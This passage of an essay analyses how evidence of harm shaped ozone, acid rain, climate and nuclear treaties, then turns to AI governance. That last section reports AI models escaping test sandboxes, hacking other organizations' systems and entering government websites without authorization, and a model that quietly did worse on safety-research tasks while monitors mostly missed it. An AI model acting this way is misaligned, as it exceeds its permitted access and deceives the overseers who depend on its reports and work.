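The dispute has since moved to the courts. *Conservatives rattled by Trump DOJ’s Supreme Court climate brief* (Chemnick, 2026) reported complaints from some of the president's allies that a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court sent mixed signals about the repeal. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that in August the administration's next major step against climate regulation appeared to be behind schedule, possibly because of a Supreme Court case.

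## How evidence about who is harmed changed state positions

Governments that accept the same evidence can still want different limits, because the harm and the cost of preventing it vary by country. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta used these two differences to predict which governments would push for a treaty and which would resist one.

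### Sorting states by vulnerability and cost

The model divides countries into four groups:

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of restraint | Bystanders, with little reason to push or resist | Pushers, which demand strict limits |
| High cost of restraint | Draggers, which resist limits | Intermediates, which want protection but find it expensive |

For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta judged vulnerability partly from skin cancer rates. They measured the cost of restraint as a share of national income.

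In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) reported that the model's predictions were largely right for ozone, with important exceptions. It classed the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. For acid rain in Europe, the model explained only the pushers well. The other three groups mostly did little, whatever their vulnerability and costs.

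Acid rain is a clear case of evidence changing a government's position. West Germany resisted emission controls for years while acid rain damaged lakes in Scandinavia. The government changed its policy in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered.

Britain's behavior shows a limit of the model, which treats each state as having a single set of interests. The environment department was willing to sign a 1985 treaty to cut sulfur emissions by 30%, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled the department.

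The model predicted countries' positions on climate less well. Ian Rowlands applied it to 24 countries and found that 11 behaved as predicted. Random guesses among his three categories of behavior would have been right about eight times. Another researcher interviewed experts in five industrialized countries, who said that political leaders in Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recommend the model only as a first estimate of where a country will stand.

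### When one state suffers more than the other

Suppose pollution harms state A twice as much as state B. Whichever state makes a cut bears a cost of 10, and each cut prevents 12 in harm to A and 6 in harm to B.

| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cuts | +2 | +6 |
| Only B cuts | +12 | −4 |
| Both cut, no payment | +14 | +2 |
| Both cut, and A pays B 8 | +6 | +10 |

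State A gains by cutting whether or not state B cuts. B loses 4 by cutting whether or not A does, so only A cuts. But B's cut would be worth 12 to A, so if A paid B between 4 and 12 to make it, both states would be better off than if A cut alone. With a payment of 8, each would gain 4.

B will cut without payment only if its own benefit from each cut exceeds the cost of 10. If researchers find that each cut spares A 15 instead of 12, B still won't cut without payment, but A can offer B up to 15. If they find that each cut spares B 8 instead of 6, B will accept any payment above 2.

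If a third state, C, suffers badly from the pollution but has no emissions to cut and no money to offer, the payoffs of A and B stay the same however large C's losses turn out to be.

### Skin cancer and the "rich man's problem"

Before 1987, most of the estimated harm from ozone loss was skin cancer, which mainly affects people with light skin. North America, Europe and Japan used about 80% of the controlled chemicals. So the Indian diplomat who called ozone loss a "rich man's problem" described his country's interests fairly accurately.

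Differences in vulnerability do not explain why rich countries disagreed. Benedick names Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden among the governments willing to act before the science was settled. People in Britain get sunburned as easily as people in Sweden, but Britain, like France and West Germany, had a large CFC producer to protect.

By 1989 researchers had identified other victims. UNEP reported that each 1% loss of ozone would increase cataracts by 0.6%. More ultraviolet light might also weaken people's immune systems, making infections more severe and vaccines less effective. These effects would be especially serious in the tropics and subtropics. About half the plant species tested were sensitive to the radiation, and some soybean varieties lost up to 25% of their yield in simulations of a 25% ozone loss. Damage to plankton and young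 fish threatened countries that relied on fish for protein.

These findings gave developing countries a reason to care about ozone, but probably not a large one. Under the 1987 limits, models predicted that the tropics would lose only 1% to 3.5% of their ozone by 2050, much less than high latitudes. By UNEP's rule, that would mean at most about 2% more cataracts in the tropics. Nobody could yet quantify most of the damage to crops and fisheries.

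### Paying for restraint: the Multilateral Fund

*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Zhao and Ortolano, draws on interviews with Chinese officials to describe how China decided to join the ozone treaty. Research by Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, helped persuade the government to send observers to ozone talks in 1986. After that, ministries argued mainly about money and trade. The State Planning Commission thought China could not afford to replace CFCs. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because the treaty's trade rules would stop member countries from buying Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. The ministries eventually agreed that China should stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

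China and India could bargain because their use of CFCs was likely to grow quickly. By June 1990 the treaty's 60 members accounted for over 90% of world production and consumption, so those members had more to fear from factories China and India might build than from the ones they already had.

At that month's meeting in London, governments created the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) says the fund will meet "all agreed incremental costs," meaning the extra cost to developing countries of obeying the limits. The amendment also says those countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving the promised money and technology.

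Right after the meeting adopted the amendment, the Indian delegate said she would recommend that her government sign, and the Chinese delegate said he would recommend ratification. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records both statements. China ratified a year later. Zhao and Ortolano consider the fund China's main incentive, though the trade restrictions and a wish to look responsible also mattered. It fits this view that China had still not accepted limits on the pesticide methyl bromide when they wrote in 2003, because it lacked commercially viable substitutes.

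The donors also wanted something in return. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, the fund has since provided $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries. That is about 0.13% of the $3,575 billion in benefits that the EPA expected the 1987 treaty to bring the United States alone. In the two-state example, A could afford to pay three times what B required. The margin for ozone was far larger, which left plenty of room for a deal.

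The fund now also helps countries reduce HFCs to protect the climate. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, down from the $965 million that the Multilateral Fund lists as its budget for the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the new sum adequate and notes that $335 million of it is carried over from earlier budgets. Donors therefore promised $360 million in new money.

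### Climate damage by country

Past damage suggests that the United States would keep less than a third of the economic benefit of its own emission cuts. Burke and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2026 that American emissions since 1990 had caused about $10.2 trillion in damage worldwide by 2020. Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* reports that $2.97 trillion of this, or 29%, fell on the United States itself. If future harm follows the same pattern, an American cut costing $10 billion would pay for itself at home only if it prevented more than $34 billion in damage worldwide. Evidence of greater harm in India or Nigeria would not change that calculation for a government that counted only American losses.

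Britain caused $1.1 trillion in damage and suffered $880 billion, according to *The US is now paying more than any other country*, a BBC Science Focus article on the same research. Most of Britain's losses came from other countries' emissions, so British cuts alone would prevent few of them.

Forecasts of future losses vary so widely that a government can find a respectable estimate to support either modest or drastic action. The OECD's *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up* (2026) projects that, under existing policies, climate change will reduce world income per person by about 3% by 2050 and 6.3% by 2100. Research published by the LSE estimates losses in a more severe case, with warming of about 2.5 °C by 2050 and no further adaptation. Welfare would fall by 8% to 19% worldwide and by 8% to 23% in poorer countries, including harm that markets do not measure.

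Economists disagree even about whether climate change will harm some cold countries' economies. Claims Journal (2022) reported on an earlier study, led by Justin Mankin, which found that American emissions between 1990 and 2014 had cost Mexico $79.5 billion but benefited Canada by $247.2 billion. By contrast, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study finds big national disparity in climate change GDP losses* describes research in which every country loses.

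Part of the disagreement comes from method. Some economists assume that economies do best at a certain average temperature, so warming helps countries that are below it. Others measure how far the weather departs from what a country is used to. By that measure, rapid warming can hurt cold countries too.

Past gains may not last. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Before They Materialise* cites a forecast by Canada's parliamentary budget office that climate change will make the economy 5.8% smaller by 2100. The effects would be very uneven, and by mid-century Alberta might gain about 1% while the Northwest Territories might lose 15%.

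In 2020 Russia published a plan for adapting to climate change that listed advantages of warming, including easier Arctic shipping and more farmland. A government that expects such gains has less reason to accept limits on emissions. A study showing that warming would harm the country overall could change its position only if officials believed it.

### The small island states' campaign

Small island states are pushers in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model because rising seas threaten their existence and they emit so little that cutting their emissions would cost the world's economy almost nothing. They formed an alliance in 1990 and campaigned to limit warming to 1.5 °C. More than 100 countries supported that limit at Copenhagen in 2009, but the accord only called for considering it later. In Paris in 2015, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, built a coalition that grew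 to include the European Union and the United States, and governments wrote the 1.5 °C aim into the treaty.

The 1.5 °C aim was a diplomatic success for countries with almost no economic power, but large emitters could accept it without accepting emission limits to match. A late draft from the Antalya summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), reaffirmed the aim while expressing "deep concern" that warming would probably exceed 1.5 °C before it peaked.

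### Famine far from a nuclear war

Research on nuclear winter also identified victims who had no part in causing the harm. In 2012 the physician Ira Helfand warned that a war between India and Pakistan could put a billion people at risk of starvation, most of them outside the two countries. He doubled the figure the next year. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University estimated how many people might starve within two years of wars of different sizes:

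| War | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | About 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, larger war | Up to 164 million | More than 2 billion |
| United States–Russia | 360 million | More than 5 billion |

The team assumed that countries would stop trading food. If the Los Alamos researchers are right about the fires, the smallest war would also cause far less hunger.

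These findings supported the case of a humanitarian movement that was already growing. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people, where scientists presented the famine research alongside evidence on burns, radiation and the limits of medical relief. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its preamble lists food security among the things the weapons endanger.

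The famine research probably strengthened these states' case more than it changed their minds. Many had demanded disarmament for decades and had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the treaty placed few new limits on them.

All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all the countries that rely on American nuclear protection stayed away from the negotiations. None of the nine has joined the treaty. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against it. A famine would harm the Dutch and the Japanese as well as the Austrians and the Irish. But the Netherlands and Japan believed they would lose protection by joining, while Austria and Ireland had none to lose. As with Britain and Sweden over CFCs, states facing similar harm took different positions depending on what they would lose by accepting limits.

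Ireland and New Zealand later proposed a UN panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since the 1980s. In a General Assembly committee vote in November 2024, 144 states supported the proposal and only France, Russia and Britain opposed it. Britain argued that the consequences were already well understood. The panel's report, due in 2027, may settle some of the dispute over soot, but a government that already expects a nuclear war to destroy its own country has little reason to change its plans if it learns that people elsewhere would starve.

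### Why evidence of harm to others often has little effect

Evidence of harm has most clearly changed the positions of polluting countries and nuclear powers when their own people were among the victims. West Germany responded to damage to its forests, and American parents worried about fallout in their children's teeth. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs after scientists found ozone loss over the countries that used most of these chemicals.

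Harm to foreigners can still matter to a government if its voters or leaders care about it, or if the government values its reputation. Otherwise the harmed countries need something to bargain with. China and India could agree to forgo future CFC production. Small island states have no comparable emissions to give up. States without nuclear weapons could threaten to build some, but carrying out the threat would make them less safe.

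The countries that most wanted to protect the ozone layer were rich and could afford to pay poorer ones to cooperate. Under the same bargain on climate change, some of the world's poorest countries would have to pay the United States to burn less oil. They could not afford this, and they consider it unjust because they did little to cause the problem. They have instead asked emitters for money, including through the loss and damage fund, but contributions are voluntary, so the fund gives emitters little reason to cut emissions.

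## Why some findings strengthened treaties and others did not

A nuclear winter would starve Americans and Russians along with everyone else, but there is little sign that this prospect changed the terms either superpower would accept. A threat to a government's own people is therefore not enough to strengthen a treaty. Three other conditions might explain why some findings led to stronger treaties: people could picture the harm, scientists could attribute it to a particular activity, or the evidence arrived at the right time. The table compares the main cases, using rough judgments for vividness and cost.

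| Finding | Vividness | Attribution | Timing | Who was harmed | Cost of restraint | What the treaty did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout in milk and teeth, 1958–61 | High | Source clear, health effects uncertain | Talks open from 1958; exposure already under way | Children, including those of the nuclear powers | Low, because tests could move underground | Banned atmospheric tests, 1963 |
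| Ozone hole, 1985 | High | Cause unproved at the signing | Protocol talks already planned; most harm decades away | Future skin cancer patients, mostly in rich countries | Low for the first cuts | Halved CFC use, 1987 |
| Ozone loss in the north, 1988 | Low | Partial | Before a scheduled review; loss already under way | People in the main CFC-using countries | Low and falling | Phased out CFCs, 1990 |
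| Nuclear winter, 1983 | High | Untestable without a war | Years before the arms treaties; harm only after a war | Everyone, including the attacker | High, because arsenals deterred attack | Set no limits based on the finding |
| IPCC's second assessment, 1995 | Low | "Discernible" human influence | Talks already open; most harm decades away | Poor countries and small islands most | High | Limited industrial countries' emissions, 1997 |
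| IPCC's fifth assessment, 2013–14 | Low | "Extremely likely" | Talks already open; harm growing | The same | High but falling | Let countries set their own targets, 2015 |
| Study of Pakistan's floods, 2022 | High | Human influence likely, its share unclear | Two months before a conference; harm already done | People in Pakistan | Low, because payments were voluntary | Created a fund, 2022 |

### Could people picture the harm?

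Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, thought the public's reaction to it had helped. Moseman (2010), in *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*, quotes him explaining that the hole sounded threatening and had a link to cancer, and that nobody was telling people to change their way of life radically. The last reason has more to do with how little people were asked to give up than with how the hole appeared to them.

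A vivid finding can win attention and research money, but the cases here give no reason to think that a treaty requires one or reliably follows from one. Nuclear winter was easy to imagine, but it produced no treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel's 1988 report contained mostly corrected satellite records and ozone losses of a few percent. Nine days after the panel announced its findings, DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs, and two years later governments agreed to a phase-out.

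### Did scientists have to prove the cause?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. When the EPA proposed rules to carry out the protocol, it assumed that the hole was unrelated to CFCs. Pielke quotes this assumption in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* to criticize the idea that policy followed scientific consensus. He adds that governments took their early steps against CFCs while official estimates of future ozone loss were falling.

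The ratio of benefits to costs helps explain why governments did not wait for proof. When a limit's benefits barely exceed its costs, a little doubt about the science can push the expected benefits below the costs. But in May 1987 White House economists valued the benefits of a freeze on CFCs and a 20% cut at about 100 times the cost. At that ratio, the expected benefits would have matched the costs even if the chlorine theory had only about a 1% chance of being right, so an official who thought the theory was probably wrong could still have supported the treaty.

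Stronger findings on climate change did not lead to stronger treaties. Between 2001 and 2021, the IPCC went from calling human influence on warming "likely" to calling it "unequivocal", while governments replaced Kyoto's binding limits with targets they set for themselves. *The role of expertise in governance processes* describes a "linear model" of policy, in which reducing scientific uncertainty produces political agreement, but climate negotiations did not follow that model. A government that expected to lose more than it gained by limiting emissions, even if the science was right, had little reason to change its position as scientific confidence grew.

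Findings that identified the cause of a problem had a clearer effect on what treaties covered. In London, for example, governments added two chlorine compounds that the 1987 treaty had left out.

### Did the evidence arrive at the right time?

Evidence may count for more when it arrives during open negotiations. The discovery of the ozone hole and the IPCC's 1995 finding both came during negotiations, and stronger treaties followed within about two years. The IPCC's 2007 report also came out just as governments were starting a negotiation with a two-year deadline, but the Copenhagen summit that ended it produced no binding limits.

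Some of this overlap is deliberate, because the Montreal Protocol requires expert panels to report before each review of its limits. A new assessment therefore precedes each scheduled decision, whether or not it influences the outcome. The dispute over when the IPCC should publish its next reports is better evidence that timing matters. Governments have failed six times to agree on a schedule, which would be unlikely if they thought the dates made no difference.

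The long delay before people would feel the harm from ozone loss did not prevent a treaty on CFCs, because the expected benefits were well above the costs even after heavy discounting. Officials usually give distant losses less weight, so fallout should have been more persuasive than ozone loss. Strontium-90 was already in children's bones when both superpowers resumed testing in 1961, whereas the White House economists were counting skin cancer deaths among people who would be born as late as 2075. For climate change, governments' estimates of costs and benefits are closer together, so a long delay can decide the outcome.

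### Haas's expert communities

In *Introduction*, the 1992 article that sets out his theory, the political scientist Peter Haas looked for the explanation in the experts who deliver a finding. Ministers facing something as unfamiliar as the loss of an invisible gas may not know what is in their own country's interest, so they ask specialists. Haas called a network of such specialists an epistemic community if its members share four things:

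- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a set of practices for dealing with the problem.

As members of an expert community take posts in ministries and international organizations, their views become part of routine policy. They can also persuade one government, which then puts pressure on others. Haas thought this had happened with CFCs. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the experts' methods ranged from persuading individuals to the "capture" of decision-making channels.

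*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) lists conditions under which other researchers have found expert groups persuasive. These groups do better when they have access to top decision makers, when they have respected numerical data, and when they shape the first debate instead of trying to sway the final decision. Cross adds that a united group should be more persuasive than a divided one, and that persuasion is probably harder when changing a policy would be expensive.

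The main criticism is that the theory exaggerates experts' influence. According to Cross, David Toke and Ronald Krebs objected that it takes experts' access to power for granted. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts need political allies and end up bargaining like everyone else. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* reports that Karen Litfin, in her book on the ozone negotiations, found the theory gave only a partial picture because competing bodies of knowledge had also shaped the treaty. Haas conceded that the international distribution of power still strongly limits how far governments follow expert advice.

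The theory fits the ozone case well. American scientists and officials worked closely together, and DuPont's adviser sat on the Ozone Trends Panel. It fits climate change less well. The IPCC's scientists largely agree on the cause of the warming, and governments take part in approving their conclusions. If agreement among experts and access to governments were enough, climate treaties should have become much stronger after 2001.

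### When governments accept an assessment

Other researchers studied the reports rather than the experts. Mitchell (2006), in *Global environmental assessments*, compared assessments on several subjects and found that their influence depended on three qualities. An assessment is salient if it bears on a choice its readers face, credible if they trust the science, and legitimate if they think the process treated them fairly. David Cash, who worked on the same research program, and his colleagues drew similar criteria from more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*.

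Readers judge an assessment's credibility, legitimacy and usefulness for themselves, so one government can trust an assessment that another doubts. Clark and colleagues pointed out that improving one of these qualities can also weaken another. For instance, the IPCC's line-by-line approval makes its summaries more legitimate to oil exporters but may make them less useful to a minister who has to act soon.

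This theory explains some failures that Haas's does not. The Pentagon dismissed Soviet studies of nuclear winter as propaganda, so those studies had little chance of changing American policy.

Many scholars of international relations doubt that assessments have much influence. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) summarizes their view that governments put security and economic concerns first and suspect one another of using information to gain an advantage. A government may also call a report biased because the consequences would hurt its interests. The four oil producers that refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 2018 report at Katowice had not blocked its summary two months earlier, so they can hardly have refused because of the science.

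### The threshold experiments

In theory, evidence of a threshold should be unusually powerful because it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They divided the students into 40 groups of ten and never mentioned the climate to them.

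Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Each student also had €20 in reserve, so nobody could lose their own money. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

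Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Threshold, in chips | Loss per student | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the threshold was known, only two groups failed, each because one member gave far less than promised. When it was unknown, four of the 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of success. Their chances were between 7% and 20%, and all four failed.

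If the threshold is 150 and everyone else contributes 15 chips, a student who contributes nothing saves €6 and gives up €0.75 in payments from the pool, a net gain of €5.25. But the group then misses the threshold, and the student loses €15. Barrett argues that the threat of this loss enforces an agreement. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't remove the incentive to contribute, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than €5.25.

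If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip after the first 100 reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, and the payment from the pool adds €0.05. A student looking after only their own money would not pay €1 for a return of €0.20. But the same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, because the group would do best by buying 200 chips, while each member does better by leaving the purchase to others.

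The same reasoning shows how precisely scientists would have to locate the threshold. If it lies within a range of *R* chips, one more chip is worth €15/*R* in reduced risk and costs €0.95 after the €0.05 payment, so buying it makes sense only if *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. Trust also fell as the range widened. The share of students who contributed at least what they had pledged was 98% with a known threshold, 80% with a range of 10 chips, 55% with a range of 20 and 18% with a range of 100.

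The limit of 15.8 is specific to this game. Doubling the loss from €15 to €30 would roughly double the range students could tolerate. A finding that a disaster would be much worse could therefore restore cooperation even if the threshold remained just as uncertain.

### How far do the experiments apply to governments?

Barrett and Dannenberg's students made one decision, whereas governments negotiate for years and can see whether others keep their promises. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a longer game, in which 240 people at an Australian university played ten rounds in groups of six. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an unknown one, so uncertainty still did harm, but cooperation did not collapse.

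Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. When the warning cut the range to a tenth of its original width, their average chance of success rose to 61%, though there were too few groups to rule out luck. A less precise warning did not help.

In other ways, cooperation was easier in the laboratory than in diplomacy. The players were equally rich, faced the same loss and accepted the same odds. Governments differ in all three respects, and some expect to gain from a warmer climate. The players also didn't answer to voters or industries, but they couldn't pay or punish one another, which governments can do.

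The experiments are good evidence that real people behave as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence of how any particular government will behave. Governments in the climate negotiations pledged less than their goal required, as did the students in the games with an unknown threshold, most of whom then contributed less than they had pledged. But governments could fall short for many reasons other than an unknown threshold, including the cost of cutting emissions.

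Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the success over ozone to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which made staying outside the treaty costly regardless of the chlorine threshold at which the ozone hole had appeared. By the time scientists worked out that threshold, the atmosphere was already well above it, so the threshold research does not explain the success.

### Did cheap substitutes make the difference?

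A simpler explanation, which fits the table well, is that governments accept limits when they have a practical alternative. The superpowers could test underground, and industry could replace CFCs, but nothing could replace a nuclear arsenal as a deterrent. In the 1990s there was no cheap replacement for coal and oil.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's commercial interests helped shape the ozone treaty. After Americans gave up CFC aerosols in the 1970s, the industry had too many factories, and its main CFCs were no longer very profitable. The substitutes promised higher margins and fewer competitors. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes a global race for the new market once producers supported a treaty.

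But DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, above even the EPA experts' estimate. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would not pay it voluntarily. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when official estimates of ozone loss fell and the threat of regulation receded. In June 1986, with the ozone hole in the news, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. That September the company publicly supported international limits.

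The substitutes had therefore been available in principle for years without leading to a treaty. They became valuable when evidence made regulation likely. Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, saw that regulation also depended on substitutes, since many people believed that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation."

The cost of limiting emissions probably explains more of the difference between the ozone and climate agreements than anything about the evidence does. Cost explains less about when governments acted on ozone and which chemicals they banned. Cheaper technology also does not necessarily lead to stronger treaties, since the price of solar power fell without bringing binding limits on emissions.

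### What a few famous cases cannot prove

The table lists seven findings on only four subjects, and their outcomes are not independent. The London negotiators were revising the Montreal treaty, and the energy industry organized against climate limits partly because it had seen what happened to CFC producers. The six possible explanations (counting the two kinds of timing separately) could combine in 64 ways if each were simply present or absent, so seven findings are too few to show which combinations lead to stronger treaties.

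These cases are also famous partly because of what followed them. According to Clark, Mitchell and Cash, international bodies completed two or three assessments a year on climate, ozone and acid rain between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Most are little known. If many of them were as clear and well timed as the famous ones but had no effect, the table overstates the effect of those qualities. Hindsight may also affect the ratings, since a finding that led to a treaty is easily remembered as vivid.

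The tests of vividness, attribution and timing are informative because a single counterexample can disprove a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient. However, they cannot show how much any of these conditions improves the odds of a treaty. To measure that, researchers would need to choose assessments without regard to their fame and rate them without knowing what governments did next.

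## What evidence about AI could change how governments rank an agreement

By December 2026, governments had two international scientific assessments of artificial intelligence, and AI systems from four leading companies had gone beyond the limits of their tests. The United States and China had agreed to talk, to open a channel for reporting incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither had agreed to limit how powerful its AI systems become. Past weapons, ozone and climate treaties suggest which kinds of evidence might change that, though there are too few of them to show how likely a change is.

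### Two scientific assessments

More than 100 independent experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Like the IPCC, they summarize research and make no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The experts had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The experts can therefore write more freely, but no government has committed itself to their wording.

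The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A government cannot easily include this statement in its payoffs because the statement gives no probability. Since Bengio leads both groups, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

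### What the companies disclosed

In July OpenAI said that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to other systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system. By December, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) also listed Google among the companies with such incidents.

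OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first responded by stopping some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because an upcoming model, Astra, showed early signs of meeting its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

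OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Since then, it has run its most advanced training without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had also disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had entered government websites without authorization.

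In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks when researchers presented the work as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items in that case, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and the company's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings, but did not announce a pause.

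### What Washington and Beijing agreed

At the White House on 24 September, President Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control." President Trump wrote that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed restrictions. The next night, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

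The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this a major achievement of the trip. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but gave no terms.

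This pledge is weak evidence that either government has changed its ranking. Neither is likely to have wanted a machine to start a war on its own, so both could make the pledge without changing their preferences. The pledge is also hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

American chip policy is better evidence about payoffs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said that keeping a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. This suggests that the US government still ranks its own lead above joint restraint. Xi sounds readier to accept limits, but a government that is behind gains more from limits on the leading country, so his words do not show how China would behave if it were ahead.

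*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, argues that the obstacles to an agreement are structural. The United States has the most to lose from limits on its own companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to. China will not let outsiders inspect its confidential training methods or its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A dispute over inspectors also prevented a total nuclear test ban in 1963, but countries could still detect many tests from abroad with seismographs and air samples.

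### Danger to the state that builds the system

Strong evidence that a state would probably lose control of its own AI system could change governments' rankings more than any other finding. Suppose two states are deciding whether to build a new generation of AI. A state gains 10 if it builds alone and loses 10 if only its rival builds. If both build, neither gains an edge and each scores 0. If neither builds, each gains 4 from calmer relations and the use of existing, safer systems.

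Now suppose that each state that builds might lose control of its system, and that this would leave both states at −20. The figures are invented, but they show how the chance of losing control changes the game:

| Chance that a builder loses control | Both hold back | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4 | +10 | 0 | −10 | Both build |
| 10% | +4 | +7 | −3.8 | −11 | Both build |
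| 30% | +4 | +1 | −10.2 | −13 | Both hold back, or both build |
| 60% | +4 | −8 | −16.8 | −16 | Both hold back |

At a 30% risk, building alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, less than the 4 from joint restraint. But if the rival builds, building is better than holding back (−10.2 against −13). Each state therefore does better to match the other, which makes this an assurance game. Below 20%, the states are still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the finding sounds alarming. Above 50%, each does better to hold back even if the other builds.

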